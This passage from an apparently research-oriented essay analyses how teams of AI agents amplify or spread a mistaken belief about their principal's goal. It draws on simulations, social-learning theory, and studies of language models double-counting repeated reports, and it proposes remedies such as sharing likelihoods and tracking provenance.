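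Suppose that in Simulation 1 someone wants the agents to press blue but has told neither of them. The set-up treats the two colours alike, so about half of all pairs should settle on red. These pairs would still win more than 90% of their trials, and no amount of practice would reveal the mistake, because the feedback only rewards agreement.

Whether the agents are overconfident depends on what the belief is about. If "the joint goal is red" means "we are both going to press red", their confidence is justified, because agreeing makes it true. For example, two agents that only need to use the same date format can settle on any format. But if the belief is about what the principal wants, the pair started with no evidence for red and often ends a trial certain of it, which is amplification by the definition used here. Whether to delete or merge customer records is a question about what the principal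 wants. Like the single-variable B, an agent in this model can't become sure of what the pair will do without also becoming sure of what the pair is supposed to do.

Announcing a loss whenever both agents press red would help the principal less than one might hope. In Simulation 1, both agents' models treat a win as certain when the agents meet at the same button, so they assign zero probability to a loss there. The models include no hypothesis that the agents agreed on the wrong button. A designer could easily add one by making a win depend on the colour, but without it the agents cannot learn, even from clear feedback, that they chose the wrong button.

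In Simulation 2, the principal wants blue, but the leader is certain the goal is red. The leader has the same model as when red was correct, so it makes the same moves with the same probabilities. The follower starts from the same prior, sees the same moves and has no other information about the colour. It must therefore come to believe the wrong goal as quickly as it came to believe the right one, within a few trials.

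The leader is unlikely to correct itself either. In the preprint, Maisto and colleagues call it "resistant to changes of mind". The leader starts with zero probability on every joint goal in which it presses blue, and Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no observation within a trial can raise that probability. The cap might restore some probability to blue between trials, but the leader's model would still count only red as a win.

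Here, the leader's goal spreads to the follower without needing amplification. The leader is certain of its own button from the start, so the follower's agreement can't make it more confident. If the leader's evidence was poor, the follower becomes surer than that evidence justifies, because it treats the leader's moves as a reliable guide to the joint goal and cannot represent a leader that is mistaken.

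Legible action also looks less benign when the leader is wrong, because the long route helps a follower learn the goal sooner whether or not the goal is correct. But the long route would also help a follower that has its own information, because it could see on the first move that the leader was heading for the wrong button. If the leader took the short route, the follower would see this only on the last move, when it might be too late to act.

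Followers in nature often have information of their own. *Misinformed leaders lose influence over pigeon flocks* reports an experiment in which researchers shifted the body clocks of birds that usually led their flocks, which gave those birds a predictable error in their sense of direction. In most cases the misinformed leaders lost influence. A pigeon's flockmates can navigate too, whereas the follower in Simulation 2 can learn about the colour only by watching the leader. A wrong leader probably keeps its influence only if the others have no information of their own and are willing to follow.

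### What the cap does

The cap of 0.7 limits how much of a wrong belief survives from one trial to the next. An agent that is 99.9% sure at the end of a trial has log-odds (base 2) of about +10, and the cap lowers this to about +1.2 before the next trial.

Agent A from the mail-order firm had raised its own confidence in deleting the old records to +9. The firm's vague reminder, worth −5, lowered that to +4. With the cap applied overnight, A would have started the day at +1.2, and the same reminder would have brought it to −3.8, a probability of about 7% for deletion. A's false confidence would have been just as high the evening before, but the cap would have kept it from becoming entrenched.

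The cap is justified when the goal can change. An agent that is certain of red today, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the goal will switch to blue before tomorrow, should start tomorrow at 70% for red. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives a more general rule for accumulating evidence when the truth can change. Under that rule, strong beliefs level off at a point that depends on how changeable the agent thinks the world is. People's choices in two experimental tasks were consistent with the rule.

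A cap has two weaknesses as protection against a wrong goal. It applies only between trials, so it doesn't help a team that makes a mistake and acts on it in one session. It also leaves both agents leaning towards the old goal. Each starts the next trial 70% confident that the goal is red and sees the other heading for red. Although the cap makes it possible to correct them, they can easily convince each other again unless somebody does.

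### Why strong priors lead to deadlock

In these models, a wrong goal spreads best from an agent with a strong prior to one with a weak prior. If both agents have strong priors that conflict, neither follows the other, and the pair fails.

This happened after the reversals in Simulation 1. White's belief was 0.7 for one colour and grey's was 0.7 for the other, so each went to its own button. Maisto and colleagues conclude that the strength of an agent's belief about the goal determines whether it imitates its partner. The maze layout probably makes the problem worse, because two agents that are confident of their goals have little reason to leave the shortest route, and on that route neither can see where the other is going until the last move.

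Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, found the same pattern in simulated humanoid robots that had learned their models from examples. Each robot had learned to perform movement A followed by either B or C. One preferred C 80% of the time, and the other preferred B just as strongly. When the robots interacted, each tried to predict and imitate the other while tending towards its own preferred movement.

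A setting called the meta-prior determined how close a robot's updated beliefs had to stay to its prior ones. The researchers tested every combination of 50 values for each robot, ranging from 0.001 to 5.

- When one robot had a high setting and the other a low one, the first led and the second followed.
- When both had high settings, each performed its own favourite and ignored the other. Their movements matched only as often as chance would produce.
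- When both had low or medium settings, up to about 1.5, their movements matched more than 80% of the time on average, and the lead passed back and forth.

At the lowest settings, the robots were so sensitive to each other that their movements became noisy and they often switched between B and C. A wrong goal could presumably enter such a pair easily, but it might not last, because the next stray movement could displace it. A team in which one agent resists influence and the others are easily influenced is more worrying. The meta-prior can also change. When Wirkuttis and colleagues slowly raised one robot's setting while lowering the other's, and then reversed the process, the robots swapped the roles of leader and follower.

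Deadlock may sometimes be a better failure than agreement on the wrong goal, because it is visible. Someone may ask why two agents ended up at different buttons, but two agents at the same wrong button look as if they succeeded. In the database example, though, the firm would still have lost data if neither A nor B gave way, because half the records would have been deleted and the other half merged.

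Teaching agents to distrust their partners makes them harder to mislead, but it also loses some of the benefits of working together. In *Computational joint action*, De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024) simulated the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable rabbit alone. Each simulated player predicted its partner's next move by combining earlier predictions with noisy observations. Pairs reliably settled on the stag only if they could see each other's actions clearly and believed that their partner was predictable. If they believed that their partner was erratic, they settled on the rabbit however well they could see.

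### From two buttons to larger teams

Pitliya and colleagues object that interactive inference relies on a carefully tailored model in which an agent's location itself reveals the goal. This seriously limits the result. An agent that moves towards red in the maze shows that its goal is red, but in the database, merging and deleting look the same while the agents are still finding duplicates. The maze agents also receive each other's exact positions and moves, while B has to work from what A's files show.

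Some coordination doesn't depend on inferring a joint goal, which counts against premise 1 as a general account. In a second part of their study, De Vicariis and colleagues analysed experiments in which two people reached for the same target with their hands connected by a virtual spring. Each person also had to pass through an intermediate point that only they could see, while keeping the force in the spring low. The pairs learned to pass through both points in a consistent order. A model in which each player predicted the partner's next movement and chose the best response, without inferring what the partner was trying to do, accounted for about 86% of the variation in their movements. When information about the partner was poor, people tended to lead at their own point and let themselves be pulled through their partner's.

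Tasks where a team must choose among several goals provide better evidence for premise 1. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) describes a framework called the Imagined We, in which each member of a team imagines the team as a single agent. Each member infers which shared goal best explains everything the team has done so far, then pursues that goal, which gives the other members more actions to explain. Together, these steps nearly amount to premises 1 and 2.

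*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* tested this framework in a hunting game with several players and more than one prey to choose from. Teams of people and teams of Imagined We agents both kept performing well by committing to a single prey, regardless of the number of prey or their speed. Agents that had only learned to maximise a shared reward did not. The Imagined We agents could also hunt alongside people. So the mechanism isn't limited to pairs with two options, and it seems to resemble something that people do. But the prey in this game were comparable goals, so the team's main problem was to agree on one. As with Simulation 1, we can learn little from this task about what happens when only one of the options is right.

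The original model is harder to apply to larger teams because the number of combinations of positions and joint goals grows quickly. Two agents in the maze have 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 combinations, and three would have 21 × 21 × 21 × 8 = 74,088. Maisto and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that an agent could keep beliefs about the "average group member's mind" instead of about every member. That would reduce the computation, but it has a drawback when some members have the wrong goal. If two colleagues are deleting records and one is merging them, the average leans towards deletion, and the agent can't tell from it whether the second deleter reached that conclusion independently or copied the first.

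Models of group opinion suggest that a strong leader would still matter. According to *Convergence to consensus in heterogeneous groups and the emergence of informal leadership*, a group can reach consensus relatively quickly if one member is stubborn, persuasive, reputable and central to its network, but the consensus is then strongly biased towards that member's initial preference. The model's members have preferences rather than beliefs about a principal's wishes, so it doesn't measure error. It does suggest that one firm member whose teammates give way, as in Simulation 2, can also steer a larger group.

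Agents can also learn these models instead of having them built by hand. The robots of Wirkuttis and colleagues learned theirs, and *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025) proposes a method by which agents learn, without communicating, to model what a teammate perceives, believes and does. Agents also don't need to follow each other's every move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Albarracin and colleagues, the agents observe only the joint outcome of each round, which is enough to make each one's beliefs depend on the other's.

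## When a returning belief is counted as new evidence

The maze agents could only watch each other. Agents that exchange messages must choose what to put in them, and this choice largely determines whether premise 3 holds, meaning whether a receiver counts a belief that comes back to it as new evidence. Suppose two people are looking for lost keys and one has just checked the kitchen. In posterior sharing, she reports her whole conclusion, that the keys are probably in the car, while in likelihood sharing she reports only what her latest look indicates, that they don't seem to be in the kitchen.

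In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three sentinels that sit back to back, each seeing about a third of the horizon, and constantly broadcast their posterior beliefs about where an intruder is. The third sentinel inferred the intruder's location by the third time step, from what the first had seen. Without messages, it didn't locate the intruder until the fifth, when the intruder came into its own view.

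Friston and colleagues point out that the sentinels' belief sharing differs from ordinary Bayesian updating. Agents that only pool observations can still disagree because their priors differ. The sentinels also adopt each other's priors, and the result resembles a "hive mind". To prevent double counting, no sentinel receives its own broadcasts. This stops a belief from returning directly to the sentinel that broadcast it, but the belief can still return through another sentinel that has adopted it.

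### A search for an object

In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when agents count a returning belief as new evidence. Their agents move around a network of locations, searching for a stationary object. An agent at the right location sees the object 80% of the time, and an agent anywhere else has a false sighting 20% of the time. So when an agent looks and sees nothing, the odds that the object is there rather than at any other given location fall by a factor of four.

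On a logarithmic scale, an agent's new belief about the object is a sum of three terms:

own prior + own latest observation + partner's message

Under posterior sharing, the partner's message is the sum of its prior and its latest observation. If the two agents started with the same prior, each counts that prior twice when it adds the partner's message to its own belief. The problem gets worse in the next round, because each agent's prior then includes everything both reported in the round before, and both send it again.

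In the first simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. Çatal and colleagues restricted the agents' movement so that they could learn nothing more about where it was. The agents still became more and more confident in those two locations, simply by telling each other their beliefs. Çatal and colleagues call this amplification an echo chamber.

The second simulation produced entrenchment. Four agents began by strongly believing that the object was at location 1, and this time they could move freely. All four eventually went there and found nothing, yet they could not rule the location out because the beliefs coming from the other three outweighed what each agent saw. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt. A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates the scale using only two possible locations. If all four agents are 90% sure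 of location 1, the odds are 9 to 1, and one agent's visit that finds nothing should lower them to 2.25 to 1. Posterior sharing multiplies the four agents' odds together before dividing by four, which gives about 1,640 to 1.

Çatal and colleagues then had the agents send only the observation term, so each agent gave the others information from its own observations. With the same starting beliefs, both problems disappeared.

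Çatal and colleagues compared the schemes over every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five runs of each. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. The measure was whether either of two agents found the object, so it would not detect an agent that was far too confident but happened to be right.

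An experiment with simulated rovers suggests that double counting a team's shared starting belief can do very little harm until that belief is wrong. In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) had teams of rovers look for valuable rocks and merge their beliefs every five steps. Naive merging counts the shared prior once per rover, while exact merging counts it only once. When the prior was correct, naive merging distorted the rovers' beliefs but left their average reward unchanged at 31.44. When every rover started out too pessimistic, giving each rock an 18% chance of being valuable instead of the true 50%, exact merging raised the reward from 26.5 to 30.9 and the accuracy of their beliefs from 72% to 95%.

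Naive merging can cause errors even when the prior is correct. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, three robots mapped a field, choosing where to go based on how much they expected to learn. Naive merging soon made them so confident that they stopped exploring, and their final error was 0.727, compared with 0.330 with exact merging. An agent that is sure what its principal wants has a similar reason to stop asking.

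### The arithmetic of an echo

The growth of confidence from round to round follows from the update rule. The figures below are a derivation with invented starting beliefs, not results from the simulations. Suppose there are only two possible goals, a wrong one and a right one, and L is an agent's log-odds for the wrong goal. With no new observations, posterior sharing gives both agents the same new value:

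L′ = L₁ + L₂

From then on they agree, so each further exchange doubles L, which squares the odds. The table gives the probability of the wrong goal after each exchange.

| Starting beliefs in the wrong goal | What the agents do | 1st exchange | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | Share posteriors | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | Share likelihoods | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
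| 0.80 and 0.40 | Share posteriors | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | Average their probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40 | Share posteriors | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.80, 0.25 and 0.25 | Share posteriors | 0.31 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The source of the agents' 60% determines whether the first step in the top row is a mistake. If both took it from the same misleading memo, the evidence supports only 60%, so 69% is already too high. If they started at even odds and each then found independent evidence, 69% is correct and the double counting begins with the second exchange. In that case, likelihood sharing leaves them slightly less confident than they should be, because they never pass on evidence from before the exchange began.

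In a team of three, an agent that assigns the wrong goal a probability of 0.80 outweighs two teammates at 0.40 but not two at 0.25. The majority favours the right goal in both cases, so the number of agents on each side doesn't determine the outcome. Sharing posteriors amplifies whichever goal the summed log-odds favour, right or wrong.

If A, B and C at the mail-order firm had announced their beliefs simultaneously, the sum of their log-odds would have been −1 (in base 2), the same as with proper pooling. Further rounds of careless posterior sharing would have taken it to −3 and then −9, a 0.2% probability of deletion. The agents would have been far too confident, but about the right goal. They originally settled on the wrong goal because A started first, and B and C saw its files before anyone had heard their doubts.

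By contrast, averaging 0.80 and 0.40 gives 0.60, and repeating the exchange doesn't change the result. Averaging the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the odds, gives 0.62, which also stays the same. Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, describe arithmetic and geometric averaging as the two popular protections against multiple counting. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) proposes active-inference agents that repeatedly take geometric means of their neighbours' beliefs.

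Averaging the agents' beliefs rules out this kind of runaway confidence, because an average can't exceed the most confident member's belief. It doesn't stop a wrong belief from spreading, though. The agent that began at 0.40 leaned towards the right goal, and after averaging it leans towards the wrong one. Averaging also fails to raise confidence when agents with independent evidence agree. Two such agents at 0.60 stay at 0.60 when they should move to 0.69.

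### When contrary evidence comes too late

Premise 4 holds that evidence from the world or the principal is too weak to offset the loop. The same derivation gives a rough idea of how weak is too weak. Suppose that in every round each of two agents independently observes something 1.2 times as likely under the right goal as under the wrong one. Both start from the same L, which they share for the same reason. Under posterior sharing,

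L′ = 2(L − ln 1.2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The evidence reduces L, and the exchange then doubles what is left. These effects cancel when L is 2 ln 1.2, a probability of about 0.59. A pair that starts above this value never recovers, even though every observation it makes counts against its belief. From 0.60, the probability of the wrong goal rises to 0.61, 0.63, 0.67, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.95, and it passes 0.99 in the seventh round.

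Proper pooling would count the starting belief once and add each new observation once. The same pair's belief in the wrong goal would fall from 0.60 to 0.51 and then to 0.42, so the pair would favour the right goal after two rounds. Averaging the log-odds after each observation would take three rounds.

Under posterior sharing, a small difference in the starting belief can change which goal a pair settles on. A pair that begins at 0.58 falls below one half in the fourth round and then becomes as overconfident in the right goal as the other pair does in the wrong one. Maisto and colleagues capped beliefs at 0.7 between trials, but that cap would be too high to help in this example, because a pair restarted at 0.7 would still become overconfident in the wrong goal.

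Delay makes correction harder. To stop the growth at 0.60, each agent needs contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.22 in the same round. After three exchanges without any evidence, when the pair has reached 0.96, each needs a ratio of about 5, and one exchange later, about 26. Depending on how often the agents have talked, the vague reminder from the firm that would have been enough in the morning may be too weak by the afternoon.

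Adding agents makes the problem worse. With three agents that each make such an observation every round, the point of no return drops from 0.59 to 0.57, and it approaches 0.55 as the team grows. More agents bring more evidence, but also more copies of the old belief. With proper pooling, a larger team would correct itself faster.

### How much language models count an echo

All this assumes that agents add up beliefs exactly as the rule prescribes, which nobody should expect of a language model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of premise 3 in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They trained two small open models to estimate probabilities from reports, then gave each model a chain of eight further reports that only relayed existing information. Each relay quoted the model's own previous score, and explicit links in the text identified it as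 a relay.

The models should not have changed their beliefs at all, but their log-odds shifted by 1.0 and 1.1 on average, in natural logarithms. The measure ignores direction, but an upward shift of that size would take an agent from 50% to about 73%. The shift is much smaller than the formula would produce, since eight doublings multiply the log-odds by 256.

The effects are larger when a model has no prior knowledge by which to judge a claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged false claims about invented people and could answer that they were unsure. The model phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies of it. Gemini Pro went from 11% to 59% with identical copies, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. An agent that rewords a colleague's conclusion may therefore make the repetition more convincing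 than an exact copy would be.

According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated agreement has a less than proportional effect on models, and they weight a message differently depending on its claimed source. This suggests that agents discount their partners somewhat, which the derivation can include as a weight w between 0 and 1 on the partner's log-odds. Two agents that both start at log-odds L then move to (1 + w)L. Any positive w still makes confidence grow without new evidence, though a smaller w makes it grow more slowly.

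When there is contrary evidence, the discount can be enough to let a pair reverse a wrong belief. At half weight, the point of no return rises from 0.59 to 0.63, and a pair that starts at 0.60 drops below one half in the fourth round. At a tenth of full weight, the point of no return is 0.88. But an agent with a constant discount also ignores most of what its partner has observed.

### What would stop the loop

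A better discount would apply to repetition but not to new observations. Suppose each agent halves the weight of its partner's message each time the same belief is repeated. With no new evidence, a pair that starts at 0.60 then settles at about 0.87 instead of rising to certainty. That is still too high if the 0.60 came from a common source, but evidence of ordinary strength can overturn it. Removing repeats altogether also seems to help. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that deleting repeated false claims from a team's messages restored correct answers.

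Telling a model to count each source only once can make it discount repeated reports too much. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as one report if they are copies and as three if their errors are independent. If they share only some of their errors, they might count as 1.3 or 1.7.

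When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Almost all of that error came from the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly exact. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, also lost accuracy when the errors were independent but gained accuracy when the reports were copies. Strong models can evidently weigh dependent reports well if someone tells them how the reports are related, but in most teams nobody does.

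An agent cannot tell from the messages alone whether two agreeing reports are independent. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two reports that make the same claim, each correct with probability p. The probability that the claim is true is p if one report is a copy of the other, and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if they are independent. For p = 0.60, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.69, as in the first row of the table. The messages are identical in both cases, so any fixed estimate is wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise, about 0.65, is still off by nearly five percentage points.

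Bara also had a small language model read memos about a fictional company and estimate its revenue, then combined the estimates with a formula that assumed they were independent. With one estimate, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, they contained it 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time. The overconfidence came from the formula, since the language model only produced the estimates, but a team that tallies its members' opinions applies much the same formula.

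When Bara grouped similar messages, the number of groups depended strongly on how the reports were written and hardly at all on how many memos they came from. The agents need a record of sources instead. When Huang and colleagues trained their models to use the links between reports, the shift after eight relays fell by about 90%, and the models became more accurate at updating on new evidence. However, the researchers supplied the links themselves, and all of the links were correct.

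Deployed systems rarely offer anything as complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in language-model agents, finds that many systems log their sources or tool use, but few connect these records across agents and memory. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) proposes a network of AI systems in which every message includes its origin, mainly so that the network can route it. B would then know that a belief came from C, but to avoid double counting, B also needs to know how much of C's belief came from B.

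The most direct remedy is for the agents to exchange observations. If they know their common prior, they can also share posteriors and correct for it by dividing the product of their beliefs by the extra copies of the prior. This gets harder with each round, since the "common prior" includes everything the agents have exchanged so far. Sending only new evidence avoids this correction, as long as each agent sends each item once and remembers which items it has received.

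For the agents at the mail-order firm, this would mean writing "the instruction says to clean up duplicates and doesn't mention order histories" instead of "we are deleting the older copies". Such messages are longer, and the receiver has to interpret them. Some designers are moving away from messages of this kind. In *Stream of Belief* (2026), each language-model agent repeatedly rewrites its belief after receiving the current beliefs of all the others. These beliefs are blocks of numbers rather than sentences, and the update doesn't separate what an agent found out itself from what it adopted from the others.

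Exchanging observations also has limits. It treats the senders as independent observers, so it fails if they have all observed the same thing. If three agents each report what the same misleading email from the firm appears to ask for, adding their reports together counts the same flaw three times. Another limit, which Pitliya and colleagues raise, is that agents can exchange likelihoods directly only if their models have the same structure. An agent whose model doesn't include deletion as an option can't use a message about how strongly an observation favours deletion.

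### What an action leaves out

A sender can remove its prior from a message, but not from its actions. Agent A deletes records because of everything it believes, including what it believed before reading the instruction and what it has picked up from colleagues. An observer that wants only the new information in A's behaviour needs a model of what A believed before, so that it can subtract the rest. The agent that Pitliya and colleagues designed does something like this when it plans. It compares what its partner would believe after an action with what the partner believed before, and adds only the difference to its own beliefs.

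At the mail-order firm, this subtraction would reverse what A infers from B's deletions. Suppose A knew that B was at +1 when it began deleting, and that A's own files had added 3 to B's log-odds. A would subtract 3 to get −2, B's original log-odds. A would then treat B's deletions as evidence for merging, and its own log-odds would drop from +3 to +1.

But A sees only the files, which show that B is deleting. They would look the same whether B was at +1 or +10, so A can't recover the −2 even if it knows that B copied. The same loss occurs at every step when a long line of agents learns from one another's actions. A could recover B's doubt by asking B how it interpreted the instruction before it opened the files.

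## When learning from others loses touch with the true goal

An agent that sees only its colleagues' files has to guess the reasons behind them. Economists call this social learning, in which people watch what others do to work out something they all need to know. Their models test premise 4, the weakness of outside evidence. In some of these models, a whole population becomes certain of the wrong answer even though everyone started with useful evidence and nobody counted a belief twice when it came back to them.

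### Information cascades

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) begins its review of the field with a simple model. Agents choose in turn between two options, one of which is right. Each agent has a private signal that points to the right option with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

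Suppose p is 70% and the first two agents both choose deletion. The third can infer that deletion is 75% likely to be right. If its own signal points to merging, that probability falls only to 57%, so it should still choose deletion. Because the third agent would choose deletion whatever its signal, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. This is an information cascade, in which agents have good reason to act regardless of their own information.

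A cascade eventually forms in this model. When p is 70%, it settles on the right option only about 75% of the time, however many agents join. If the agents could see each other's signals, a large group would almost certainly choose the right option.

By the definitions used here, a cascade spreads an error without amplifying it. Agents in the cascade know that it rests on very little evidence, so a single new public signal can break it, even if that signal is no more informative than one agent's private signal. A clear note from the mail-order firm would therefore stop a cascade of deletions.

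The order of choices also matters. If the first agent has even slightly better information than the others, the second agent should already defer to the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the juniors from deferring. The firm could similarly have asked B and C how they read the instruction before showing them A's files.

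### Misjudging what partners are like

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, describe a much worse failure. Their model has a very large population and an unknown state that can take any value within a range. Each agent receives one private signal about the state at the start. In every later round, it chooses one of two actions, then meets a random agent and sees which action that agent chose. Agents never observe how well their own actions turn out.

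An agent's action depends on its belief about the state and on its type, a fixed leaning such as a taste or a tolerance for risk. For a team of AI agents, the state would be the goal the principal intended, the private signal would be an agent's reading of the instruction, and the type would be a partner's bias, such as a tendency to delete when in doubt.

If the agents know how common each type is, they learn the true state in the long run. The first theorem shows that, for any state, an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of types can make almost everyone certain of that state, whatever the true state is.

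Some errors do less damage. Under a technical assumption, the second theorem shows that any error leaves only finitely many states that the population can come to believe in. Beliefs may then still depend on the truth, but only coarsely.

### How beliefs decouple from the truth

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a very large team is cleaning up the database, and the firm's intended goal is a number from 0 (keep every old record) to 100 (delete every one). Each agent repeatedly decides whether to delete or keep a doubtful record. The agents think their biases vary in such a way that if everyone believed the goal was 80, 80% of them would delete, and likewise for every other number. In fact their biases vary a little more than they think, which pulls behaviour towards an even split. When everyone believes the goal is x, the share that deletes is

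50 + 0.9 × (x − 50)

The agents' expectations are therefore never wrong by more than five percentage points. The following steps use a simplified version of the model that Frick and colleagues also use to explain their proof. In it, everyone sees the whole population's behaviour each round and responds only to the latest round.

1. The firm wants 80. The agents' first actions reflect their own readings of the instruction, and by observing these actions everyone arrives at a belief close to 80.
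2. In the next round, everyone acts on that belief, adjusted for their own bias. They expect 80% to delete, but only 77% do.
3. They have no doubts about their picture of one another, so they conclude that the goal must be 77.
4. They now act on 77 and expect 77% to delete, but 74.3% do, so they lower their estimate again.

The process stops only at 50, where the expected and actual shares are the same. If the firm had wanted 20, the agents would have reached 50 from the other side.

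| The firm wants | Belief at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 60.5 | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 48.7 |

Frick and colleagues write the stopping condition as

F̂(θ\*(ω̂)) = F(θ\*(ω̂))

ω̂ is the state everyone believes in, and θ\* is the type that would be indifferent between the two actions under that belief. F gives the actual share of agents below that type, and F̂ gives the share agents expect. Except at the ends of the range, a belief can last only if it satisfies this condition, which does not include the true state. Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. Over time, agents rely less on their own first signals and more on each other's behaviour, which depends on the truth only through beliefs.

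The agents also have no reason to suspect a mistake once they have settled, because what they see matches what they expect.

Other errors lead to more extreme beliefs. Suppose 1% of the agents delete everything regardless of the goal, and the others don't know it. The others then see slightly more deletion than they expect in every round, and the team's belief drifts to 100. In an example from Frick and colleagues, consumers who even slightly underestimate how many product recommendations are fake become certain that the product is of the highest possible quality.

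Misjudging partners' biases can also amplify a wrong goal, even without double counting. This is the only mistake agents make in this model. They know that their partners learn from others and correctly allow for it, given what they believe about the types. No one needs to start with a wrong goal, and in the example everyone starts close to the right one.

### How long it takes

The theorems describe the very long run, so they are of limited use for predicting how a team that works for an afternoon will behave. If the agents in the example misjudged each other by at most one percentage point instead of five, they would still approach 50, but after 100 rounds they would have reached only 54.

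In the full model the drift is far slower, because agents respond to the average of everything they have seen rather than to the latest round. By a rough calculation from Frick and colleagues' formulas for late rounds, halving the distance to 50 in the five-point example would take about a thousand times as many rounds as the agents had already completed. If their biases varied twice as much as they thought, it would take only about four times as many. A small error about partners therefore mainly endangers agents that interact for a very long time, and a short-lived team would have to make a larger error to drift as far. Frick and colleagues note that stopping the interaction early can improve the outcome when agents misjudge each other.

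### One learner with direct evidence

The same small error does little harm to a single agent that learns about the goal directly. Suppose the agent sees a stream of hints from the firm and expects 80% of them to favour deletion if the goal is 80. The goal is 80, but only 77% of the hints favour deletion, so the agent concludes that the goal is 77. The hints depend on what the firm wants, not on what the agent believes, so the share in the next batch is still 77% and the agent's estimate stays at 77. Frick and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Robert Berk to show that such a learner ends up approximately right whenever its error is small enough.

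There are exceptions. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) finds that when a lone learner's data fit several explanations equally well, an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which one it adopts. An agent reading a log that fits both merging and deleting would be in a similar position.

### Fewer possible goals

The agents in the example drift only if other possible goals are close to the one they believe in. If the firm could only want 20 or 80, agents who believed in 80 and saw 77% deletion would keep believing in 80, because 20 would explain the observation far worse. They would also stay at 80 if the possible goals were ten points apart. If the goals were two points apart, they would drift to about 60.

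The third theorem generalises this. For any finite set of states, everyone learns the truth if the error is below a certain threshold, but that threshold shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Frick and colleagues conclude that simplifying what people have to learn can help, even if detail is lost. A principal could apply this by asking for one of two clearly described jobs rather than for "a sensible amount of clean-up".

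This protection depends on agents observing each other privately, so that each sees a different sample of actions. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, study agents that act in turn and all see the same history, which is closer to a team with a shared log. In that setting, arbitrarily small errors about types can ruin learning even when there are only two possible states.

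Learning from others can lose touch with the true goal because each new action becomes less informative as the group grows confident. Once almost every agent is sure of the goal, an agent's action depends mostly on the shared belief and its own bias, and hardly at all on what it knows privately. Agents would then behave in nearly the same way whatever the true goal was, so a tiny misjudgement of their biases is enough to make a wrong goal look like the best explanation. If agents underestimate how many partners have strong leanings in either direction, the group's beliefs keep cycling and never settle.

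### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Each agent in the 2020 model gets only one private signal, whereas a language-model agent can get more information by rereading the instruction, running a test or asking the principal. Frick and colleagues also consider what happens if private signals keep arriving. They find that long-run beliefs then depend on the truth, and that a small enough error about types has only a small effect. But if the signals are weak enough, beliefs still end up close to a fixed state that does not depend on the truth.

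Rereading is probably the weakest of the three remedies. A second look at an ambiguous sentence will often produce the same interpretation, so it may remind an agent of its doubts without giving it new evidence. A test helps only if its result depends on what the firm wants, since feedback based only on agreement would reward any goal the team shared. The firm's answers give the agent new evidence about the goal, as long as it keeps asking.

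An agent that can pay for more information may still settle on the wrong goal. Frick and colleagues' 2021 paper also models a single agent that buys information. As the agent grows more confident, further information is worth less to it, so it buys less. If information is free, slightly misreading the replies does no harm. If information has even a small cost, the same misreading can make the agent certain of the most extreme state. Suppose that B asks the firm whether to delete certain records, and that a busy manager sometimes says yes without reading the question. If B slightly underestimates how often this happens and asks less carefully as it becomes surer, the model predicts that B will end up certain that the firm wants as much deletion as possible.

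Agents in these models also never revise their assumptions about one another. If they allowed for several possible distributions of types, including the true one, they could not all become certain of the same state regardless of which state is true. They might still fail to learn the goal, because different combinations of goals and biases can produce the same behaviour. An agent that is uncertain about its colleagues' biases is therefore safer than one that is confident in a slightly wrong estimate of them.

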